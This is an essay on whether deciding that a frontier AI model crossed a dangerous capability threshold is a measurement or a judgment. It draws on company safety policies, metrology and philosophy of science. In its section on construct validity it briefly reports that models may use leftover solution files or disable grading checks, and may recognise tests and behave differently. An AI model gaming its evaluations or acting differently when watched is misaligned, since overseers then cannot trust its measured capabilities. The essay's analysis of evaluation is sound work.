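# Is deciding that an AI model crossed a dangerous capability threshold a measurement or a regulatory judgment?

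## What a crossing determination is, and the two views of it

Before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new frontier model (one at or near the limit of what AI systems can do), the company tests it for a few abilities that could help cause large-scale harm. The main ones involve biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The companies publish capability thresholds, which describe how much ability would call for stronger safeguards or restrictions. A crossing determination is the official finding that a model has or has not reached one of these thresholds.

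A finding of "crossed" can delay a release, further restrict who gets access, or stop development. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and its main competitors soon followed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Governments have also started to make their own findings. US Executive Order 14409, for example, created the designation "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

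### Capability, compute and risk thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical capability threshold. It covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. The threshold includes no number, and whether a model crosses it depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted.

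A compute threshold, by contrast, is just a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, though the developer may rebut the presumption. Several US state laws use 10^26. Anyone with the training records can count the operations, and a developer can forecast the total before the model exists. But the count is a crude guide to danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2026 that these figures have no strong technical basis, since the Biden administration first chose 10^26 in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models with less computing. For that reason, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends compute only as a first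 filter.

Risk thresholds limit the harm itself by stating how likely and how severe it may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might require that the chance of criminals doing a given amount of damage rise by no more than a set number of percentage points, but nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably for AI.

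So the more informative a metric is about harm, the harder it is to measure, and capability falls in the middle. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out the level of capability at which a model would exceed it, and then test for that capability. Companies do not always make this link explicit. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company only partial credit for this, because its capability thresholds are not explicitly tied to that definition.

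### From test to consequence

A crossing determination comes at the end of a chain of steps, and the steps differ in kind.

| Step | Question to answer | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat model | Who might cause which harm, and where would the model help? | Policy, with expert advice |
| Define the capability | How much help is too much, and compared with what? | Policy |
| Build the tests | Which tasks can stand in for the capability? | Laboratory work |
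| Elicit performance | What is the best the model can do on them? | Laboratory work |
| Estimate the error | How far off could the result be? | Laboratory work |
| Apply a decision rule | Does an uncertain result count as a crossing? | Policy |
| Attach consequences | What must the developer now do? | Policy |

A threat model is a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it to a ladder leading up to a gate, which is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few. The model adds some, and its importance depends on how much closer they bring that actor to the gate. This is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does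 at a harmful task with the model than with the resources available without it.

Measuring uplift requires someone to choose a baseline. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the lower of two biological thresholds compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For a separate threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A later baseline makes the uplift look smaller, and no experiment can show which year is right.

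The middle of the chain is more like ordinary science. An evaluation is one or more tests meant to show what a model can do in a dangerous domain. OpenAI uses two kinds, automated tests and "deep dives". The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company chose beforehand as signs of a possible crossing. Deep dives are slower and more expensive, and include probing by human experts and studies in biology laboratories. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release.

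A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even so, the company treats the result as a lower bound, because a determined user may later get more out of the same model. The difference between the performance measured in testing and the best the model can do is called the elicitation gap. It is one source of the measurement uncertainty that a laboratory in another field would state next to its result.

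OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 illustrates the last steps. The company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra was at this level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its monitoring. In further tests, Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September,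 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards.

The decision rule here was in effect "act as soon as a crossing cannot be ruled out". A company that acted only on a demonstrated crossing could have seen the same August results and carried on as before for another 25 days. The choice between these rules depends not on the test scores but on which mistake is worse, a needless delay or a dangerous model under weak protection. Here the delay was expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used extra computing equal to roughly a fifth of the computing it monitored.

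### The measurement view and the judgment view

On the measurement view, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a fact about the model, much as weight is a fact about a metal bar. If two laboratories weigh the same bar and get different answers, one of them has made a mistake or the scales need work. Likewise, a model either can or cannot give a novice a certain amount of help, whoever runs the test. Competent testers should come to agree, and where they disagree today, the tests need to improve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator, describes company practice in similar terms, with developers comparing evaluation results with the thresholds to determine whether a model has crossed them.

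Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They argue that outsiders cannot verify a crossing because companies word their thresholds differently and often rely on internal, proprietary tests. They propose common minimum thresholds and a shared procedure for measuring against them. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would measure expected harm, calculated for each route of attack as *N* × *P* × *h*, where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the difference between the expected harm with the model and without it.

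For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If the model doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, and the model accounts for $40 million of it. If the limit is set in dollars, two auditors with the same data should reach the same finding.

Anterola and colleagues do not have the data yet. They describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative, and for biology they found the evidence too limited to support any number. They also multiply the harm by a factor for how the model is released, since people can copy and modify a model whose weights (its trained parameters) are public. The result therefore depends on both the model and its release conditions, whereas the simple version of the measurement view treats a crossing as a fact about the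 model alone.

The judgment view starts from the threshold's wording, since neither "significantly help" nor "many hardened systems" has a clear boundary. Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, but going from those two targets to "many" took human judgment. On this view, a crossing determination resembles granting a licence. An authority that licenses a power station works from general standards and extensive evidence. The evidence narrows the choice, sometimes to almost nothing, but officials still decide, give reasons and answer for the result.

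The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. After two and a half years under its own policy, the company (2026) reported that its pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Its current policy does not specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Under this policy, developers should instead make a strong argument for safety, though Anthropic concedes that people may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

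Defenders of the measurement view can cite some of this evidence. Anthropic blames the immaturity of evaluation science, and they can argue that the science will mature. But by Anthropic's account, the laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. If that continues, the science could improve every year and its results could still come too late for each decision.

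Many people in the field hold some mixture of the two views, in which a measurement feeds a judgment. OpenAI's framework states that test results inform the determination, which "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic's threshold for automated research also mixes the two. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress over the normal pace, but it is met if the company observes "or expects" the doubling and automation is a "plausible" cause of much of it.

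The mixed view has a neat version and a messy one. In the neat version, an authority fixes the capability, the limit and the decision rule in advance, and a laboratory then reports whether the model exceeds the limit. In the messy version, the laboratory also uses judgment in choosing tests, deciding how much effort to put into elicitation and deciding when to stop looking, so the score the authority receives already reflects other people's choices. Which version is more accurate depends on how much discretion the laboratory steps involve.

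### Why the answer bears on who should decide

Five kinds of institution could have a part in the finding:

- Developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test their own models and make crossing determinations under their own policies.
- Independent evaluators, such as METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, are outside specialists who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models for the state.
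- Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, enforce legal duties.
- Security agencies have classified knowledge of attackers and weapons that other testers lack.

A testing body is an institution that runs evaluations and reports results but cannot order anything. A deciding authority is one whose findings have consequences for the developer. OpenAI was both in the case of Astra.

That double role is tolerable if a crossing is a measurement, because the developer knows the model best and a false report would be exposed when outsiders repeated the test, provided they had the access to do so. If a crossing is a judgment, repeating the test settles little. Whoever makes the finding is deciding how much danger other people will bear, and a company with a product to sell has a conflict of interest in that decision. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate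 actors to say how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic itself writes that it is probably best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate.

Independence alone does not solve the problem. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement depends on a "generational" improvement that the company never defines precisely. It proposes taking the finding away from developers and replacing the wording with a number. Development would halt when a model's time horizon reached two months, meaning roughly that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The post acknowledges that this number is somewhat arbitrary. An outside evaluator would then only have to measure, whereas under the present wording the same evaluator would be exercising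 a regulator's discretion without being answerable to the public for it.

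## What measurement science requires of a threshold finding

A finding that a model crossed a numerical threshold, such as a time horizon of two months, is a measurement only if people agree on what the number describes and what to do when a result is close to it. Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for both, and they make a fairly strict test of the view that such findings are measurements.

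The rules come from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a joint body of eight international organisations. Its *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM; JCGM, 2012) defines the terms. Its *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) explains how to work out how far off a result may be. A third guide, JCGM 106, explains how to decide from an uncertain result whether an item meets a limit. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes it, as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012).

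### What exactly the test measures

A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure, and its definition must be specific enough for different laboratories to measure the same thing. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod. Steel expands as it warms, so the definition must include a temperature, such as "the length of the rod at 20 °C". A laboratory that accurately measures the rod at 23 °C has measured a different quantity and must correct for the expansion.

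An AI model's score depends on many more conditions than the length of a rod does, including the tasks, the tools, the computing budget and whether the safeguards are on. The number of attempts alone can change how two models compare. Suppose one model has an even chance of solving any task each time it tries, while another always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest. Both score 50% on a single attempt. With five attempts, the first model solves about 97% of the tasks at least once and the second still solves 50%. An attacker who can try again and recognise success would much prefer the first model, so "50% task success" does not define a measurand, the quantity to be measured, until the number of attempts and the other conditions are specified.

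Many AI evaluations do not state precisely what the evaluator measured, according to *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* by Keller, Steed and Bergman. The three work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union tell evaluators to define what they want to measure before running any tests, and to list what the definition leaves out. But this guidance covers only automated tests with automatic grading. It excludes tests of agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks) and uplift trials with people, which are the tests closest to the harms that the thresholds describe.

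Any definition leaves some vagueness. The ends of a steel rod are never perfectly flat, so its length depends slightly on where it is measured. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of the uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition. Better instruments cannot reduce it. For a rod it is usually tiny, and the GUM's method treats it as negligible. For a phrase like Anthropic's "significantly help", it could be most of the uncertainty. If one panel of biologists takes the phrase to mean that a novice completes half the steps of a protocol, and another takes it to mean all of them, more trials will make each panel surer of its own answer but won't resolve their disagreement.

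A company can avoid much of this by letting a procedure define the quantity. Engineers do this with Rockwell hardness, which is the number that a standard indentation test gives. A company could likewise define a capability as the success rate on a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions. This is probably the easiest way to give the measurement view a proper measurand. But people outside the laboratory care about what a person could do with the model, not about the score itself.

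### Construct validity

A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. Keller and colleagues point to claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on a model's accuracy on a benchmark of maths problems. Accuracy may go together with reasoning ability, but someone has to show that it does.

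The idea comes from psychology, where in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to check a test when there was no accepted standard to compare it with. They proposed checking its scores against the predictions of a theory. A theory of anxiety, for example, predicts that people will be more anxious just before an exam than a week after it, and an anxiety test gains support when its scores match such predictions. Tests for dangerous capabilities are in much the same position, because nobody can wait for an attack to happen to validate a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

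Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought these ideas into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which divides construct validity into separate checks, including whether a test covers the whole construct and whether its scores predict the outcomes that matter. A test can give a precise score and still fail both checks. For example, a multiple-choice biology test with 10,000 questions would have a sampling error of at most about half a percentage point. But growing a pathogen also takes laboratory skill, which the questions leave out, and novices with a high-scoring model might still fail to grow one. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when its models passed the quick biology tests and the company still could not tell whether the risk was high.

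A score can also reflect something unrelated to the construct. The International Network warns that models may find solution files left in the testing environment, or disable the checks that would have failed them, and so score highly without solving the task. Experts can also misjudge how hard a test's questions are for a model. In NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical work from February 2026, the agency estimated how hard each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was for 22 frontier models. The estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels the question writers had assigned. Experts who sort the steps of a cyberattack into easy and hard may likewise be wrong about which ones will stop a model.

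In a 2025 position paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach and colleagues separate the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the test, and the resulting scores. They argue that keeping the definition separate from the test lets people with other kinds of expertise join the debate over what the concept should mean. For a decision about whether a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold, these people would include weapons specialists and public officials. A laboratory can show them that a definition is unworkable, but it cannot determine how much help from a model is too much.

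### Getting the same answer twice

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people repeat the same procedure with the same equipment, in the same place and within a short time. AI models often answer the same question differently, partly by design, since a setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word. But the International Network notes that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider's servers group requests together. Testers can account for this variation by running each task many times and reporting the spread. The spread can also distinguish results with similar averages. NIST found that models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems but were more consistent on one set across repeated tries at the same question.

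Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the place, the people and the equipment all change. The measurement view predicts that competent laboratories will reach the same finding, so it depends on reproducibility. A laboratory can copy a software test exactly, but the model is harder to hold constant. According to the International Network, different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision or limits how much text the model can take in. The Network advises evaluators to compare a small first run with the developer's published scores, or with other published results, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty set-up, but it makes later agreement with the developer somewhat weaker evidence, because the outside laboratory may have adjusted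 its set-up until its scores roughly matched the developer's.

JCGM counts two measurement results as compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty in the difference. Suppose one laboratory reports a success rate of 46% and another 54%, each with a standard uncertainty (the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 4 points. If their errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The 8-point gap is less than twice that, a common limit, so the results are compatible. But if the threshold is 50%, one laboratory will find the model below it and the other above it. Opposite findings therefore need not mean that a laboratory made a mistake, contrary to the simple version of the measurement view.

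Laboratories also need a shared reference. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to such a reference. For a shop scale, the chain leads back to the kilogram. Where no natural unit exists, metrologists can agree on a reference material, as laboratories do when they measure certain hormones against a World Health Organization standard. AI evaluation has no established equivalent. In principle, a model with public, frozen weights could serve as one. Every laboratory would test it alongside each new model to check that the laboratory's test setup gives the expected score.

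Shared tests are another possibility. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started testing models on data it withholds from developers, beginning with models that process both images and text. This prevents models from learning the answers in training, but it also means outsiders can't check the questions.

### How far off the result may be

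Measurement uncertainty describes the spread of values that the quantity being measured could reasonably have, given the evidence. The GUM sorts the components of this uncertainty by how people estimate them. Type A estimates come from statistics on repeated readings, and Type B estimates come from anything else, such as a calibration certificate or a tester's experience. Metrologists express both as standard deviations and, if the errors are independent, combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

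The Type A part is straightforward for AI, though Keller and colleagues note that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. Near a success rate of 50%, a test with 155 independent tasks has a standard uncertainty of about 4 percentage points. The test that OpenAI built for Astra included 20 flaws, and with 20 tasks the uncertainty is about 11 percentage points.

The choice of statistic depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error bars because they account for which questions happened to be in the test. Some pairs of models differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy matters more for deciding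 whether a model has crossed a threshold, since attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in a benchmark.

AI evaluation falls furthest short on Type B estimates. JCGM's example of a measurement that changes the thing measured is a voltmeter, which draws a little current from the battery it is testing and so lowers the voltage. An electrician can correct for this using the known resistances of the meter and the battery. A model may also behave differently when it picks up signs of a test, but researchers have no equivalent of the known resistances to correct for it. The International Network points out that a model may recognise a test without putting this into words, and that measuring such unspoken awareness is still an open problem. Elicitation causes a similar problem. OpenAI knows that its best result is a lower bound, but it needs other evidence to estimate how much higher the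 true figure is.

After ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation of AI systems, NIST wrote that it was still developing ways to capture uncertainty and carry it through to the final result. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 call for comments, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

### A worked example

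Suppose a developer has solved all of these problems and set its threshold at a 50% success rate on a well-defined population of cyberattack tasks. In testing, a model scores 46%, with a standard uncertainty of 4 percentage points. Has the model crossed the threshold?

The measurement gives only a probability that the model has crossed the threshold. The 50% threshold is (50 − 46)/4 = 1 standard uncertainty above the 46% score. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the testers had no strong expectations beforehand, there is about a 16% chance that the true success rate is 50% or more, because that share of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above its centre.

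Turning the 16% into a finding requires a decision rule, which OIML defines as a documented rule for how to take uncertainty into account when accepting or rejecting an item. "Clear the model if it scores below 50%" ignores the uncertainty, so it doesn't meet that definition. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the British accreditation body for laboratories, explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot define a valid decision rule on their own. Under the 50% rule, clearing a model that scored just below the threshold would be wrong almost half the time.

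A guard band is a margin between the threshold and the score below which the laboratory clears a model. Suppose the developer wants to be at least 95% sure that any model it clears is truly below 50%. If measurement error is normally distributed, the margin must be 1.645 standard uncertainties, which is about 6.6 points here. The developer would then clear only models that score below 43.4%, so it would not clear this one.

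The margin can also go on the other side of the limit. OIML describes a police radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should act only on readings of about 107 km/h or more. This protects innocent drivers but lets some speeders go. A developer that wanted similar protection, at 95% certainty, would accept restrictions only if its model scored at least 56.6%. For scores between 43.4% and 56.6%, the finding depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

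Another way to set the rule is to compare the losses from the two possible errors. A miss clears a model that is over the threshold, and a false alarm restricts one that is under it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, restricting the model has the lower expected loss when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). At 16%, the developer should therefore treat the model as over the threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and the same model counts as under the threshold. With *p* at 16%, the finding changes when a miss is about 5.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

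The 95% guard band also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It is the right choice for someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad, whether or not the person who picked 95% considered that ratio.

So far the example has left out the elicitation gap. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests that a determined user would get 5 points more than the testers did, with a standard uncertainty of 4 points. A metrologist would correct for this, as for the expansion of the steel rod. The estimate becomes 51%, with a standard uncertainty of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. The probability of a crossing rises from 16% to about 57%, with no change to the model and no further testing.

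| Decision rule | Uncorrected score: 46%, uncertainty 4 points | Corrected score: 51%, uncertainty 5.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Clear only if 95% sure the model is below 50% | Not cleared | Not cleared |
| A miss costs 20 times a false alarm | Treat as crossed | Treat as crossed |
| Both errors cost the same | Treat as not crossed | Treat as crossed |
| Restrict only if 95% sure the model is at or above 50% | No restrictions | No restrictions |

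Prior expectations would change the figures again. A factory can base its expectations on past output. In one example from OIML, 90 of every 100 resistors from a machine meet the specification. Inspection with a small guard band cuts the share of bad resistors among those sold from 10% to about 1%, but the factory also throws away 7 good ones. An AI developer has only a handful of earlier models, and each tends to be more capable than the last. If the trend across those models had pointed to a score of about 50%, give or take 5 points, the 16% in the earlier example would become about 22%. Statisticians could reasonably disagree about whether to use the trend at all.

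The choice of rule also affects how thoroughly a developer will want to test. The 95% guard band encourages more testing, because a developer that used only 20 tasks would need a score below about 32% to clear its model, compared with 43.4% for one that used 155. Under the speed-camera rule, a developer that wanted to avoid a finding could test less, because a 20-task test would lead to restrictions only at a score of about 68% or more.

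### A rule fixed in advance

Metrology separates a measurement result from the rule that turns it into a finding. The laboratory is responsible for the 46% and the 4 points. OIML treats the choice of limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of error, and leaves it to others to say how to make such decisions in general. Philosophers dispute whether those consequences should also influence the laboratory's own work. But somebody has to choose the rule, and expertise in running the tests does not settle which rule is right.

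Defenders of the measurement view can reasonably reply that the choice is a policy decision, but one an authority needs to make only once, before anyone tests the model. The tester would then have no more discretion than a police officer whose radar shows 109 km/h, who does not have to decide how fast is too fast. OIML offers some support for this, noting that a suitable economic model can reduce the problem to direct calculation. Scientists can also limit their own discretion by preregistering their methods before they collect data. The International Network considers this best practice for AI evaluations, including review and approval of draft reports before the testers start work on the model.

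The reply works for the last step, from the uncertain result to the finding, but less well for the earlier steps. In the example, a tester who left out the elicitation correction would report a 16% chance of a crossing, and one who included it would report 57% from the same runs. Under a fixed rule that treats a false alarm and a missed crossing as equally bad, they would reach opposite findings. The authority could close this gap by also fixing the elicitation procedure, including the tools, computing budget and number of attempts. But the finding would then cover only what the model can do under that procedure, and users may soon discover better techniques. The authority could update the procedure for each new model, but each update would be a policy choice. Without updates, its results would be repeatable but would eventually describe an outdated way of using the model.

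The reply also depends on a threshold that a laboratory can measure against. OIML limits its method to items with a single measurable property, defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value. A success rate on a specified population of tasks can meet that condition, at least approximately. "Significantly help" does not define such a property, so a laboratory using a decision rule would still have no single value to compare with the limit.

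## Whether values enter a technical finding

If a laboratory wrongly reports that a model has not crossed the threshold, people could die. Whoever sets the decision rule has to weigh that risk. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether the scientists who run the tests must weigh it too. If they must, deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is partly a value judgment, even when an authority has defined the threshold precisely and fixed the rule in advance.

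### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic version of the argument ("qua" means "in the role of"). It has four steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
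4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner argued that people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

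The second step holds for science in general. In the introduction to *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Heather Douglas writes that a gap always remains between the evidence and the theory. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

The claim "This model has not crossed the threshold" carries the same kind of risk as the claim about the drug. In the earlier example, where one kind of error was worse than the other, the model had a 16% chance of being over the threshold. A laboratory can say that this model has not crossed the threshold only if it considers a 16% chance small enough, and it cannot use statistics to decide that.

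In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas gives values an indirect role, helping a scientist judge which errors are tolerable. Values are still not evidence, so a developer that hopes to release a model can't count that hope as a reason to think the model is safe.

### Reporting a probability instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first step. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A physician who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the batch is clean than a veterinarian who wants to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist accepts or rejects the batch, at least one of them gets the wrong standard. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability and let each user decide.

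This fits AI well because the same test results can inform several decisions. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall published weights. A 16% chance that the model crossed the threshold might therefore be tolerable for hosting the model but not for releasing its weights, and a finding of only "not crossed" omits that probability.

Jeffrey also quoted the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that what people call accepting a hypothesis is choosing an action. This describes a crossing determination well, since its purpose is to trigger safeguards or let a developer go without them. On this view, the laboratory supplies the 16% figure, someone else decides whether to clear the model, and "this model has not crossed the threshold" is a decision to clear it, phrased as a statement of fact.

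Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. A scientist who says the probability is 16% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 16%, and that could also be a mistake with serious consequences. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not "accept" hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

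Rudner's answer matters more when the tester is less sure of the probability. The error of a police radar is well established, so stating it carries little risk. But the size of the elicitation gap is a rough estimate, and a tester who reports the uncorrected 16% has in effect accepted that the gap is zero. If that is wrong, an authority may clear a dangerous model because of a number that looked neutral.

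### Choices inside the laboratory

Douglas makes this problem harder for Jeffrey by arguing that scientists take inductive risks before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Officials who read only the final report can't weigh the risks it leaves out.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and in 1978 reported how many had liver tumours. Other pathologists examined the same slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The published version of Douglas's paper gives the number of rats with tumours in each reading:

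| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification that was supposed to be clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Counting borderline growths as harmless could lead to weak regulation and harm to the public, while counting them as tumours could impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the pathologists' reading.

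The same table also partly supports the measurement view. In all three readings, rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than undosed rats, so the pathologists agreed that there was an effect but disagreed about its size. The readings also differ less when each is compared with its own control group. At the middle dose, the share of rats with tumours ranges from 18% to 54%, a factor of three, but the excess over the undosed rats ranges from about 16 to 35 percentage points, a factor of just over two.

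People who grade AI evaluations face similar borderline cases, such as whether a novice's laboratory protocol would have worked. They can cancel out some of their strictness or leniency by also grading novices who had no model, without knowing which novices had one. This blinding can fail because graders may recognise a model's writing style, just as the pathologists could recognise the higher doses from other damage to the liver.

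Interpreting the results carries a further risk. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours, which some scientists took as a sign that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose. Douglas points out that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a 1% increase, so the apparent threshold may only be the limit of what the study could detect. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

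An AI test in which the model never succeeds has the same weakness. If a model fails a task 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still be 5.8%, since a model with that rate would fail 50 independent attempts about one time in 20. At that rate, an attacker who can try thousands of times would be very likely to succeed.

### Hedged findings

Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues for keeping moral and political values out of scientific findings altogether. He reasons on democratic grounds that legitimate institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set a society's goals. Liam Kofi Bright (2017), in *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, finds a related defence in the work of W.E.B. Du Bois.

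Betz agrees that answering yes or no under uncertainty requires a choice about which errors to risk. But he denies that scientists have to answer yes or no. They can report a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say that they don't know. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. Authors give a full probability distribution only at the highest level, and at the lowest they may report only that a process is poorly understood.

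A tester who followed Betz would not write "not crossed", but might report that the model solved 46% of 155 tasks with certain tools and a certain computing budget. The tester might add that the probability of a crossing is 16% if better elicitation would not raise the score and 57% under the assumed 5-point correction, and that nobody tried further training. The tester can report all of this without deciding which error is worse.

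Douglas anticipated this argument in her 2009 book. In a passage that Betz quotes, she argues that a scientist must still decide whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this decision is also a moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until no serious doubt about it remains. He argues that a full admission of ignorance can be as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic.

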